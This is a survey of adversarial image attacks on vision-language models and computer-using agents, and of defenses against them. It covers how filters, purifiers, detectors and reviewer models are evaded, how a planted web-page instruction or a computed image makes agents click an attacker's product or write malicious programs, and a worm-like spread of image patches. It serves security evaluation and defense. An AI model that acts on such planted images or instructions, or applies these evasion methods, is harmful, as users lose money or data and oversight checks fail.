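The training wouldn't help with written words, because it protects mainly against changes close to the training budget, and a note on an apple changes some pixel values by far more than 4/255. FARE also trains the new encoder to match the old one's output on clean pictures. For an apple with a note reading "iPod", the output to match is the vector that led CLIP to label the apple "iPod".

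Unusual photographs may also be harder because an encoder that has learned to ignore faint but useful patterns has less information to use when the object is small, partly hidden or in a strange setting. Jia and colleagues suggest that training tailored to artificial changes does not generalize to naturally occurring misleading images. Conversely, a defense such as Dyslexify, which switches off CLIP's ability to read text, gives no obvious protection against pixel changes.

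### Compression, resizing and blurring

Filters work with any model, including one whose weights are secret. The simplest are meant to destroy the attacker's pixel pattern while leaving the scene recognizable. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy applied eight of these simple filters to 50 pictures altered with VISTA and showed the results to GPT-4o and GPT-5. The table gives the attack's success rate at their lenient threshold of 0.3.

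| Filter | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
| JPEG compression, three quality levels | 90–94% | 90–96% |
| Resizing, two sizes | 90–92% | 94–96% |
| Added random noise | 68% | 68% |
| Median of neighboring pixels | 78% | 64% |
| Average of neighboring pixels | 62% | 56% |

With 50 pictures, the small differences for compression and resizing could easily be chance. JPEG mostly discards fine detail, so VISTA's changes evidently don't depend on that alone. Averaging was the best defense, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time. The study doesn't report how well the models described ordinary pictures after filtering, and blurring would presumably make small text harder to read. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 altered pictures through the normal web pages of three commercial chatbots, which may process images in unknown ways. The attack still succeeded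 with 92% of the pictures.

Compression worked much better in another test. In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) attacked LLaVA-1.5 directly at 2/255, which lowered its accuracy on VQAv2 from 86% to 45%. JPEG compression raised it back to 68%, and random changes to the picture raised it to 70%. A small change computed for one model is probably more fragile than VISTA's larger changes, which have to work on models the attacker can't see.

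The attacker did not plan for the filter in either test. An attacker who expects blurring can include it in the search and keep only changes that still work after blurring. Compression is a little harder to include because it rounds numbers, and rounding has no useful gradient, but the attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a filter resizes pictures at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random sizes.

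### Purification and detection

Purification uses a generative model to redraw the picture. Usually, a program adds noise to mask the attacker's changes, and then a diffusion model, which has learned to turn noise into realistic pictures, removes the noise step by step. Liu and colleagues note in their review of defenses that purification can also alter ordinary pictures and lower accuracy.

A defense like this can look stronger than it is. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, explains that when a defense runs many network computations in a row, each on the output of the last, the gradient may shrink to almost nothing or become enormous. An ordinary gradient attack then fails even if harmful pictures still exist. An attacker can get around this by computing the gradient as if the purifier returned the picture unchanged, then testing each candidate on the real system. The attacker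 can also make larger changes that resemble real objects, which a purifier might keep as part of the scene.

Detectors look for signs of tampering and reject suspicious pictures. They take extra time and, as Liu and colleagues point out, may block normal ones. A detector is usually another neural network, so an attacker can try to fool it along with the main model by minimizing

A(x + δ) + λ D(x + δ)

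where A is low when the main model gives the answer the attacker wants, D is the detector's suspicion score, and λ sets how much weight the search gives to avoiding detection. Even if the attacker can't see the suspicion score, repeated attempts reveal which pictures get through.

### Checking the answer with more questions

PDA, the defense that Xu and colleagues propose, varies the question and leaves the image unchanged. A language model that does not see the image rewrites the user's question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions about single visual facts. The vision-language model answers all 15. The language model then combines each group of three answers into one, and a majority vote among the five results decides the final answer. The idea is that an image change computed to spoil the answer to one question may not spoil the answers to many others.

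When LLaVA-1.5 7B was attacked at 2/255, PDA raised its accuracy from 44.5% to 75.4% on VQAv2 and from 24.8% to 57.0% on ImageNet-D, a set of synthetic pictures of objects. PDA also raised accuracy on clean ImageNet-D pictures from 62.5% to 75.8%, so some of the gain under attack probably comes from asking better questions rather than from resisting the attack. On LLaVA-1.5 13B, the full version of PDA took 15.5 seconds per picture and a simpler version took 5.5, compared with 4.5 without PDA.

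An attacker who knows about PDA can look for an image change that works on average over many versions of the question. Xu and colleagues tried this attack, and accuracy fell only slightly, to between 70% and 74% on VQAv2 and between 53% and 55% on ImageNet-D.

However, Xu and colleagues' attack was rather weak. It left undefended LLaVA with 45% accuracy on VQAv2 at 2/255 and 39% at 8/255, while Schlarmann and colleagues' attack left the same model with 2.9% at 2/255 and 0% at 4/255. The two studies seem to score answers differently, since their accuracy figures on unaltered images differ by about 12 points, but that difference is hardly enough to explain the gap. A released FARE encoder kept 70.3% accuracy under Xu and colleagues' attack, while the best FARE result in Schlarmann and colleagues' own test at the same budget was 40.7%.

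Attacks on the vision encoder pose a more basic problem for PDA. All 15 questions rely on the same encoder, so if it represents the wrong scene, the answers may be consistently wrong and voting would not correct them. This is plausible because O-Attack succeeded with questions it had not optimized for. Xu and colleagues tested transferred images on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and PDA raised accuracy by 5 to 10 points. But they don't give these models' accuracy on clean pictures, so it is unclear how much the attack had lowered it.

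### Attacks that adapt to the defense

Defenses have long shown strong early results and then failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Many of them made gradients useless to standard attacks, but adversarial images still existed. New attacks that worked around the useless gradients circumvented seven of the nine defenses.

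Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem in defenses for language models. They tested 12 defenses against text jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attacks used text, but the defenses included detectors and training on known attacks, which developers also use for images.

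The method was a loop in which a program, often another language model, proposed an attack, tried it on the complete defended system, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. One defense, Meta SecAlign, trained a model to ignore a prepared set of injected instructions. Attacks from a standard test succeeded against it 2% of the time, while these adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Three of four detectors let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. One successful attack looked like an ordinary office policy that required deleting a file. A detector could hardly block such text without also blocking legitimate messages.

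Adversarial training can still be useful despite the failure of Meta SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues say that it has given meaningful robustness only when the attack runs inside the training loop, as in Mądry and colleagues' method, and only against the kinds of attack used there. They also consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks with little overhead, although stopping determined attackers requires other measures, such as limits on what an agent may do.

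### What a credible test requires

A test should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works and can optimize against the whole system, including its filters, detectors and voting schemes. Running old adversarial images through a new filter only shows whether the filter stops those images. Nasr and colleagues also argue against tightly limiting the attacker's computation. They think a defense should not count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day.

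A failed attack is evidence that a defense works only if the attack is strong. The attack should reduce an undefended model's accuracy to nearly zero, and the damage should grow with the budget. Schlarmann and colleagues found that their attack for making a model output an exact sentence was much less successful with 500 steps than with 10,000, so a shorter test could have made a vulnerable model look safe. If a defense uses randomness, the attack should average over it, and if a defense blocks gradients, researchers should also try attacks that don't need them.

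Results for a defense should include accuracy on ordinary pictures, the share of harmless pictures that a detector rejects, and the extra time per picture. They should also cover larger budgets and other kinds of attack, since training against pixel changes does not stop attacks that use written words. When another model judges whether an attack succeeded, people need to check its judgments, because an attack can fool that model too. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

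Tests of text defenses should include human attackers. In a competition with over 500 participants, people found attacks against every defense they faced. On a smaller set of cases, they collectively succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Automated attacks are more reliable for pixel changes, but human creativity may matter just as much for signs, logos and other misleading content that doesn't depend on gradients.

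Outside attackers also have less reason to stop looking for weaknesses early than the people who built the defense. Mądry and colleagues released their networks as a public challenge in 2017, and Nasr and colleagues urge other researchers to make it similarly easy for outsiders to test their defenses. A defense that survives these tests may still fail against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

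## Whether larger models, more data and longer reasoning helped

Developers would need fewer special defenses if models became robust simply by getting better. Since 2014 they have added parameters, trained on more data, released new versions that combine many changes, and let models reason for longer before answering. Each could affect visual attacks differently. The kind of attack also matters, because a model that copes with noise or a partly covered object may still fail on pixel changes computed to fool it.

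### Size and data against ordinary damage

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They added noise to pictures, laid geometric patterns over them, degraded their quality and tried artistic versions of familiar objects. An attack succeeded if a model misclassified a picture it had classified correctly before the change. None of the attacks used gradients, so the results mostly measure resistance to ordinary damage.

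The average success rate, in percent, fell slowly as training sets grew:

success rate = 55.5 − 3.16 log₁₀(number of training images)

An 18,000-fold increase in training data, from the smallest set to the largest, would lower the rate from about 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in parameters lowered it by about as much, 13.4 points. However, models with more parameters also tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59), so each figure probably includes some of the effect of the other factor.

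Scale also helped within model families, where comparisons are cleaner. CLIP models with the same architecture were almost always more robust when trained on more images. In the DINOv2 family, which was trained on unlabeled images, larger models did better, and the largest had the lowest attack success rate of all 36 models, 10.3%. But two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as much data only came close to that result. DINOv2's developers had curated its images carefully, and Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data quality, architecture and training objective matter more than raw scale.

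In vision-language models, size is a less reliable guide. *MVTamperBench* (2024) tested them on tampered video clips. In the VILA1.5 family, the 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the smaller and larger versions, though the 13- and 40-billion-parameter versions improved with size. Molmo-1B did better than several medium-sized models from other families. The choice of encoder may matter more. Among the models Jia and colleagues tested, those with the newer SigLIP2 encoders did best overall on difficult natural photographs and misleading words, perhaps because of more varied training data.

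### Size against computed pixel changes

Size seems to help much less when an attacker can use the model's gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study that attacked several open vision-language models, including LLaVA, with projected gradient descent. Neither a larger language model nor a higher image resolution made them more robust.

The largest LLaVA model did resist handwritten words much better than two smaller ones with the same encoder. The two results are compatible because the encoder's output still contains information about a clock when a note is placed beside it, and a better language model can use that information. An attacker who uses gradients through the whole model can keep changing the encoder's output until the language model answers wrongly, and can repeat the process for each model size.

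Studies of text attacks also found little benefit from size alone. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Howe and colleagues in which larger language models were modestly more robust on most tasks, but not reliably so. It also cites a study in which models with more pretraining were easier to jailbreak.

### Adversarial training at a larger scale

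Making models larger helps more clearly when developers also train them on attacked images. Debenedetti and colleagues argued in 2023 that scaling up computation is not enough for adversarial robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robustness from model size and training set size. They used CIFAR-10, as Mądry and colleagues had in 2017.

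Robustness rises with both quantities, but the projected accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. That is still far above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues' network scored under a 20-step attack. The limit is partly due to a flaw in the test. Zimmerli and colleagues note in their summary of the work that some of the attacked images also fool people. If a picture of a cat has changed so much that people no longer see a cat, a model that gives another answer is not clearly wrong.

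The AdvXL project showed in 2024 how well this approach could work on larger photographs. According to Zaremba and colleagues, its best model has about 1 billion parameters and was trained on about 5 billion examples, nearly 4,000 times as many as ImageNet's training set contains. It classified 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, and 71% under a strong attack at 4/255. Earlier work had scored more than 10 points lower.

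That is real progress, but the test allowed only small changes to the image. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), which fits AdvXL encoders to LLaVA, reports that AdvXL was also trained with a limit of 4/255. The 71% therefore applies to changes of the size the model was trained on, and O-Attack's main test allowed changes four times as large.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) examines whether larger language models need proportionally more computation for this protection. The models classify text, for example as spam or not. The researchers measured the computation needed to find attacks and train on them until a strong text attack succeeded no more than 10% of the time. Larger models reached this target with less computation relative to their pretraining. But no model of any size reached it when trained on a weaker attack, so a larger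 model evidently doesn't make up for a poor attack. Mądry and colleagues had seen much the same when they trained image classifiers against a one-step attack.

### Newer generations of models

A new version of a commercial model usually differs from the old one in size, data, training and filters all at once, so comparing the two can't show which change helped. The comparison can still show whether users are better protected. M-Attack's reported success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 29.1% on GPT-5.4, which at first sight suggests that they are.

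However, these two figures are based on different thresholds for success. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which introduced M-Attack, counted an attack as successful if the similarity rating was above 0.3. Nie and colleagues required a rating above 0.5, as did Wang, Ma and colleagues in their study of PRAF-Attack. The table shows M-Attack's results and the threshold used in each of the three studies.

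| Model | Rating needed | M-Attack's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Above 0.3 | 95% |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.5 | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Above 0.5 | 23.0% and 29.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.3 | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Above 0.3 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Above 0.5 | 42.8% |

The stricter threshold and a different set of pictures together account for a drop of 27 points on GPT-4o alone. The original result is also weaker under a still stricter test, with GPT-4o's descriptions containing every keyword that people had assigned to the target image in only 13% of cases.

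The best evidence that GPT models became harder to fool comes from Wang, Ma and colleagues, who tested both generations with the same pictures and threshold. M-Attack and their own stronger attack both did much worse on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o. The Claude models show the opposite trend. M-Attack did better on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than on Claude 3.5 Sonnet even though the criterion had become stricter. (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured only 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so this trend is less certain.)

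#### Why an old attack can mislead

The success rate of any one attack is only a lower limit on a model's vulnerability. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced M-Attack-V2, which shows how much an attack can improve while the target model stays the same.

M-Attack works on one random crop of the altered picture at a time. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients from two successive crops had a cosine similarity of almost zero, even when the crops shared many of their pixels. A transformer's patches lie on a fixed grid, so a slight shift changes the contents of every patch and with it the gradient. Much of the search was therefore pulling in unrelated directions. They describe the gradient from one crop as

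g = μ + ξ

where μ is the part that all crops have in common and ξ is peculiar to that crop. Averaging over K crops keeps μ and shrinks the rest. If the peculiar parts were independent, ten crops would reduce their typical size to about a third. In practice, the similarity between successive gradients rose to about 0.2.

This, together with other refinements such as extra target images and a better choice of surrogates, raised the success rate from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Testing GPT-6 Astra only with the older attack would therefore have overestimated its robustness. The same is true of GPT-5.4, on which O-Attack had a 77.2% success rate. There is no O-Attack result for GPT-4o, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.4 is more robust than GPT-4o against the strongest attack.

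The weakness extends to the GPT-6 and Claude 5 families, but the rates for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't show that GPT models have become easier to fool since GPT-5.4. Some of the researchers who reported these rates also introduced the original M-Attack, and if they kept its threshold of 0.3, that alone would make their rates higher than those of Nie and colleagues.

VISTA's results at small perturbation budgets are also a poor basis for comparing model generations. Five of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's numbers exactly match M-Attack's results on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 in the paper that introduced it. The five are those for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 8/255 and for all three of their models at 4/255. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence and may be a copying error.

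A test of content moderation avoids the problem of thresholds because the model only has to label an image as safe or unsafe. Nie and colleagues altered images that showed violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking scenes. GPT-5.5 recognized 76.3% of the originals as unsafe but only 9.1% of the altered versions. Claude Opus 4.8's rate dropped from 65.7% to 1.0%.

### Longer reasoning

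Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported that longer reasoning made o1-preview and o1-mini more robust to attacks without any adversarial training. In one test, a web page contained a hidden instruction to output the word "COMPROMISED" instead of answering a question. With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. People who tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest.

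More reasoning did little, however, when a request was ambiguous, since an attacker could often find a wording that did not clearly break the rules. An attacker could also get o1-mini to reason less, which made it easier to fool. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but made them less robust if others could see the intermediate steps. Each extra step is another place where the model might reveal something it should withhold.

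#### OpenAI's image tests

For the image tests, Zaremba and colleagues gave a vision-capable version of o1 a list of class names and asked it to classify pictures. One set was ImageNet-A, the difficult but unaltered photographs that Jia and colleagues also used. The other contained pictures that Dong and colleagues had altered, with a budget of 16/255, to fool Bard in 2023. Accuracy improved on both sets as the model reasoned for longer.

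The rise in accuracy on the altered Bard pictures is weak evidence of robustness to visual attacks. Accuracy also rose on the unaltered versions, so longer reasoning may have improved the model's classification in general. The researchers did not create new pictures to fool o1 or vary the strength of the attack, as they had in most of the text tests. They name stronger image attacks as a subject for future research.

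Later tests with such attacks found no reliable benefit from reasoning. M-Attack succeeded on 94% of pictures with o1 and 95% with GPT-4o. It succeeded on 81% with the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and 78% with the ordinary version, and on 35% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode and 37% without it. With about 100 pictures per model, the differences within each pair could easily be due to chance. O-Attack and VISTA gave similar results on newer models.

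#### Bad instructions and wrong percepts

Reasoning can help with an instruction planted in a web page because the model usually reads it correctly. The model can then notice that the planted instruction conflicts with the user's request and ignore the planted one. Zaremba and colleagues say that a model must also be able to tell data from instructions and know the relevant rules, and that their results concern only how well it applies those rules.

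A computed image causes the error earlier, in the encoder. Suppose an attacker managed to make

g(x + δ) = g(x_target)

where g is the target model's own encoder. The altered picture and the real target image would then give the language model exactly the same input. No amount of reasoning about that input could tell them apart, just as a person who reads a false but coherent description of a room can't work out what the room really contains.

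Actual attacks only approximate this. Some models' descriptions still mentioned details of the original scene, and reasoning could in principle use those details. A model could also crop the picture and look again, which would give it new vectors. That may not help much against M-Attack and its successors, because their pixel changes have to work on random crops as small as half the picture.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports results that fit this explanation. In tests of vision-language models, mostly small ones, step-by-step reasoning greatly improved robustness, but only in models that were already fairly robust, for example through adversarial training. Model size did not explain the difference. A robust encoder presumably preserves enough of the original scene for the language model to reason about. If so, longer reasoning would help most when combined with a better encoder.

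### Consistency on easy questions

Models also make visual mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times.

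The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% on a stricter measure, which estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times in a row. If c of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One wrong answer in six lowers this from 1 to 5/15, or a third. The score for a family is the product of the values for its four questions.

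The drop is smaller than it would be if errors were spread at random. In that case, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The top models do better because their errors are concentrated in a few questions.

Kelly and colleagues did not ask anyone to answer the same question repeatedly, so the 85.8% also has no human equivalent. Individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the 136 original questions, less often than the best models were on the full set. People and models differed more clearly by type of question. On a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on the visual ones and worst on mathematics, and the models did the opposite.

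About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving the image, most often from misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. Another model, Claude Fable 5.2, classified the errors, but a second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed almost the same share of errors to misperception. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses across models.

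More reasoning again did little for vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 points on visual ones. Larger models from the same company were usually more consistent, though Google's mid-sized Gemini 4 Neon scored higher overall (85.8%) than its flagship, Carbon (80.5%).

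Newer versions were much more consistent on visual tasks. The consistency score rose from 30.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, and from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers selected questions that at least one of seven earlier models got wrong, but none of these four models was among the seven, so the selection doesn't explain the gains.

A computed attack can fool a model that has good ordinary vision. GPT-6 Astra answered 96.8% of the questions correctly on a single try, but M-Attack-V2 fooled it 60% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 91.7% correctly, and M-Attack-V2 fooled it 97% of the time.

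Ordinary errors can also be useful to an attacker because different models often fail on the same image. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers out of a possible 108, while the other three accounted for only 11 in total. Someone who wanted to mislead models from several companies could look for such images by trial and error, without using a surrogate model or gradients.

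## How a deceptive image becomes an agent's action

If a model controls a browser or a computer, its wrong description of a picture can lead to the user losing money or data. Before acting, an agent resizes the image, labels the things it could click and extracts a short command from the model's answer. An attack that fools a model in a chat window can fail at any of these steps, so experiments on agents have to check what the agent did as well as what the model wrote.

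### One step of a computer-using agent

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into four stages. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a carpet. The agent first takes a screenshot and lists the elements it could click, each with a label such as "A" or "21". Some agents draw the labels onto the screenshot, and others list them as text taken from the page's code. Next, the model receives the request, the screenshot, the list and a record of earlier steps. It writes a response, which might explain that item 21 matches the request. An ordinary program then searches the response for a command such as "click 21" and discards the rest. Finally, the program finds the element with that label and clicks it. The page changes, and the cycle starts again.

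In symbols, one step is

action = execute( parse( f(request, history, labels, resize(s)) ) )

where s is the screenshot and f is the model, including its vision encoder. An attacker who controls one picture on the page controls a small part of s and nothing else.

Resizing can destroy fine pixel changes before they reach the encoder. The labels can also change between page loads. If the shop reorders its results, a product labeled 21 may be labeled 17 the next time the page loads. A picture that always makes the model write "click 21" would then make the agent select someone else's product.

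### Where an attacker's image can enter

Many entry points are open to anyone. A seller can upload a product photo, and a stranger can post an image on social media, send it as an email attachment or add it to a shared code repository that a coding assistant later opens. *AdInject* (2025) studies attacks that reach web agents through online advertising. The attacker does not need to break into the website or the agent in any of these cases.

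A deceptive image can do harm in two main ways. It can make the model misread the scene, for example by mistaking a sweatshirt for the trousers the user wanted, so that the agent carries out the user's request on the wrong object. It can also contain an instruction the user never gave, such as to send a file to some address, which the model then follows. The difference matters for defense because a model can in principle learn to ignore instructions in images, but it can't ignore what images show and still do its job. Some computed images fit neither description well, since they raise the probability of a particular command, but no one knows how the model interprets them.

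### Wrong beliefs about products

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested web agents on 200 tasks in a shop, a classified-ads site and a forum, all built for research. The attacker could change one picture or one piece of text in their own listing. Some attacks aimed to make the agent believe something false, for example about a product's color or price, and others aimed to make it take an action, such as adding the attacker's product to the cart. An attack succeeded if a script confirmed that the agent had reached the attacker's goal. Pixel changes were limited to 16/256, and the picture took up less than 5% of the page.

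Many web agents of the time used a small open model, called a captioner, to describe each picture in words for the main model. An attacker can compute gradients through the captioner even if the main model is secret. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the main model was GPT-4o.

| What the attacker changes | How the attack reaches GPT-4o | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the listing | GPT-4o reads it | 40% |
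| Picture, computed on the captioner | Through the captioner's description | 31% |
| Picture, computed on four CLIP models | Through GPT-4o's own caption of the picture | 19% |
| Picture, computed on four CLIP models | Through the screenshot alone | 10% |

The altered pictures got the attacker's text into 92% of the captioner's descriptions, but GPT-4o acted on that text in only about a third of cases, compared with 67% for the older GPT-4V. Wu and colleagues guess that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give untrusted text less weight than the user's instructions.

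When there was no captioner to attack, success depended partly on how prominent the picture was. In a separate simulation, the CLIP-based attack succeeded 13% of the time when the picture was one-sixteenth the size of the screenshot and other text described the original product. It succeeded 55% of the time when the picture was half the size of the screenshot and had no such text beside it. A phone app that shows one large picture at a time may therefore be riskier than a crowded web page. Transfer attacks have improved a great deal since 2024, so the 10% and 19% probably understate what an attacker could now do to an agent of that generation.

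Extra checking by the agent did not reliably help. In one design, a second model reviews the agent's actions and can send it back to try again. When the reviewer received only clean captions, the attack's success rate fell from 31% to 25%. When the attack reached the reviewer too, the rate rose to 36%, because the reviewer approved more bad actions and rejected some good ones. An agent that proposed several actions and scored them showed the same pattern, with 26% for a clean scorer and 38% for an attacked one. Chance could explain some of the increase from 31% to 36%, which is only ten of 200 tasks, but a reviewer that receives the same altered image is not an independent check.

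#### A shopping agent with two different models

Paredes La Torre (2026), in *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, built a small online shop and an agent that takes commands such as "buy a sweater". The study tested two open models, each in 630 trials per condition, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Two attacks followed the model's own gradients and differed only in their starting point. The basic iterative method starts from the original picture, while projected gradient descent starts from a random point within the budget. A third, CLIP-based attack pushed the picture's vector away from its original position in four CLIP encoders, without using the agent's model.

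| Condition | LLaVA-1.5 7B: correct purchases | LLaVA-1.5 7B: attack success | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: correct purchases | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.2% | – | 98.3% | – |
| Basic iterative method | 47.4% | 52.6% | 93.5% | 6.5% |
| Projected gradient descent | 46.2% | 53.8% | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| CLIP-based attack | 33.1% | 66.9% | 84.5% | 15.5% |

Paredes La Torre defines a successful attack as one that makes the agent buy the product the attacker wanted, but every success rate equals 100% minus the share of correct purchases. The rates therefore seem to include ordinary mistakes, which LLaVA made in 9.8% of trials without any attack. The three attacks reduced LLaVA's share of correct purchases by 42.8, 44.0 and 57.1 percentage points, and Qwen's by 4.8, 6.0 and 13.8.

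Part of the gap between the models probably comes from their encoders. LLaVA-1.5 uses the same type of CLIP encoder as one of the four that the CLIP-based attack targeted, so that attack was close to a direct attack on LLaVA. Qwen2.5-VL has its own encoder. This difference can't explain the gap under the other two attacks, which used each model's own gradients. Paredes La Torre suspects a difference in architecture and leaves the cause to future work.

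The attacks on Qwen may have been weak. An attacker with a model's weights should do at least as well as one without them, but the CLIP-based attack did about twice as well as those that used Qwen's weights. This is a well-known sign that a gradient attack isn't working properly. Han and colleagues also reached 92.5% on the previous version, Qwen2-VL, with a more careful white-box attack. So the low rates are poor evidence that Qwen2.5-VL would make a safe shopping agent.

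#### Robots

A deceptive image can also make a robot fail at its task. Paredes La Torre's review of earlier work describes a 2024 experiment by Wang and colleagues on robots controlled by vision-language models, in which a small patch in the camera's view reduced task success to 0%. Causing this kind of failure is easier than making a robot do something the attacker has chosen, but it can still hurt someone if the robot is carrying a heavy load or working near people.

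### Images computed to produce a command

Han and colleagues designed their attack, WebMirage, around the label problem. They compute the pixel changes over many versions of a page, moving the attacker's product to different positions and surrounding it with different competitors. For each version they work out which label the product would get and raise the probability of a click on that label. In simplified form, they look for

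min over δ of the average over page versions k of [ −log P(click on label(k) | page k with the altered picture) ]

The target response changes with the page, so the image has to make the model choose this product wherever it appears. The attack also optimizes the image for only the words in the response that affect the action, which are identified by analyzing the agent's code. This shortened the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

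The researchers tested WebMirage on 2,250 tasks, 1,710 of them on 13 public websites and the rest in a research shop. They kept only tasks in which the agent, without an attack, worked properly and chose a product other than the attacker's. An attack succeeded if the browser clicked the attacker's product. The table compares WebMirage with two older image attacks and an attack that inserts written instructions into the page.

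| Agent | Written instructions | VWA-Adv (image) | Chameleon (image) | WebMirage (image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 6.2% | 14.5% | 16.7% | 90.0% |
| WebVoyager | 5.0% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 85.4% |
| VisualWebArena, text list of elements | 9.6% | 8.9% | 18.4% | 96.2% |
| VisualWebArena, labels on screenshot | 4.8% | 9.3% | 16.6% | 95.8% |

These figures are for page layouts used to compute the attack. On new layouts of the public sites, WebMirage's success rate fell by only 1.6 to 8.1 points, while VWA-Adv's fell almost to zero. With a budget of 8/255 instead of 16/255, the average success rate on shopping tasks was still 73.2%. Home-service sites, where profile pictures are often small, were the hardest to attack, with success rates of 69% to 80%.

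After clicking the wrong product, SeeAct usually went on to complete the task with it. It made the purchase, booking or selection the attacker wanted in 86.9% of tasks, 3.1 points below its rate of wrong clicks. Most of the difference came from pages that failed to load, blocking pop-ups and login requirements, not from the agent noticing its mistake.

When the attacker's product was visible but irrelevant to the request, the agents chose it only 1.8% to 3.0% of the time. The picture therefore seems to influence the choice among plausible products rather than make agents click whatever the request. A seller would want that effect, and a shopper who checked the order later might notice nothing odd.

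An attacker needs the target model's weights to reach the high rates, and all six main models were open, with 4 to 34 billion parameters. The attack still succeeded 81% to 94% of the time on close relatives of the model used to compute the picture, but only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on models from other families. Image jailbreaks show much the same pattern.

#### Patches that write a program

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that control a whole Windows computer. The model in such an agent writes short programs that move the mouse, type and open applications. The researchers computed image regions, called malicious image patches, that make the model write an entire program the attacker chose. One of the two programs exhausted the computer's memory, and the other opened a pornographic website. The patch filled about a seventh of the screen and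 was either part of the desktop background or a picture in a social media post. An attack counted as successful only if the model's output matched the attacker's program exactly.

A patch computed for one request on one screen always worked there but never on a different screen. The researchers then computed patches for 12 requests and 12 screens at once, which took 20,000 to 28,000 optimization steps, compared with at most 3,000 for a single screen. These patches worked on new requests and new screens every time when the model always chose its most probable next token, and 75% to 90% of the time when it sampled tokens at random in the usual way.

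The patches succeeded less reliably when other parts of the agent changed. With a different program for finding and labeling the elements on the screen, success rates ranged from 24% to 98%. In another test, the agent had to open a browser and find the social media site before it reached the patch. On new screens, the patches succeeded in 38% to 67% of cases, depending on the target program and on how randomly the model chose its words.

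A single patch could control three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, but it failed on a closely related fourth that the researchers had left out. The length of the required output may explain why WebMirage succeeded on related models and this patch did not. If a transferred picture gave each correct token a probability of 0.9, the model would write a 10-token command correctly about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), but it would write the shorter of the two malicious programs, which had 33 tokens, correctly only about 3% of the time (0.9³³).

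Aichberger and colleagues also describe an attack they did not test, in which a patch could make an agent like or share the post that contains it. Each hijacked agent would then show the patch to others, so the attack would spread like a computer worm.

### Instructions that the model can read

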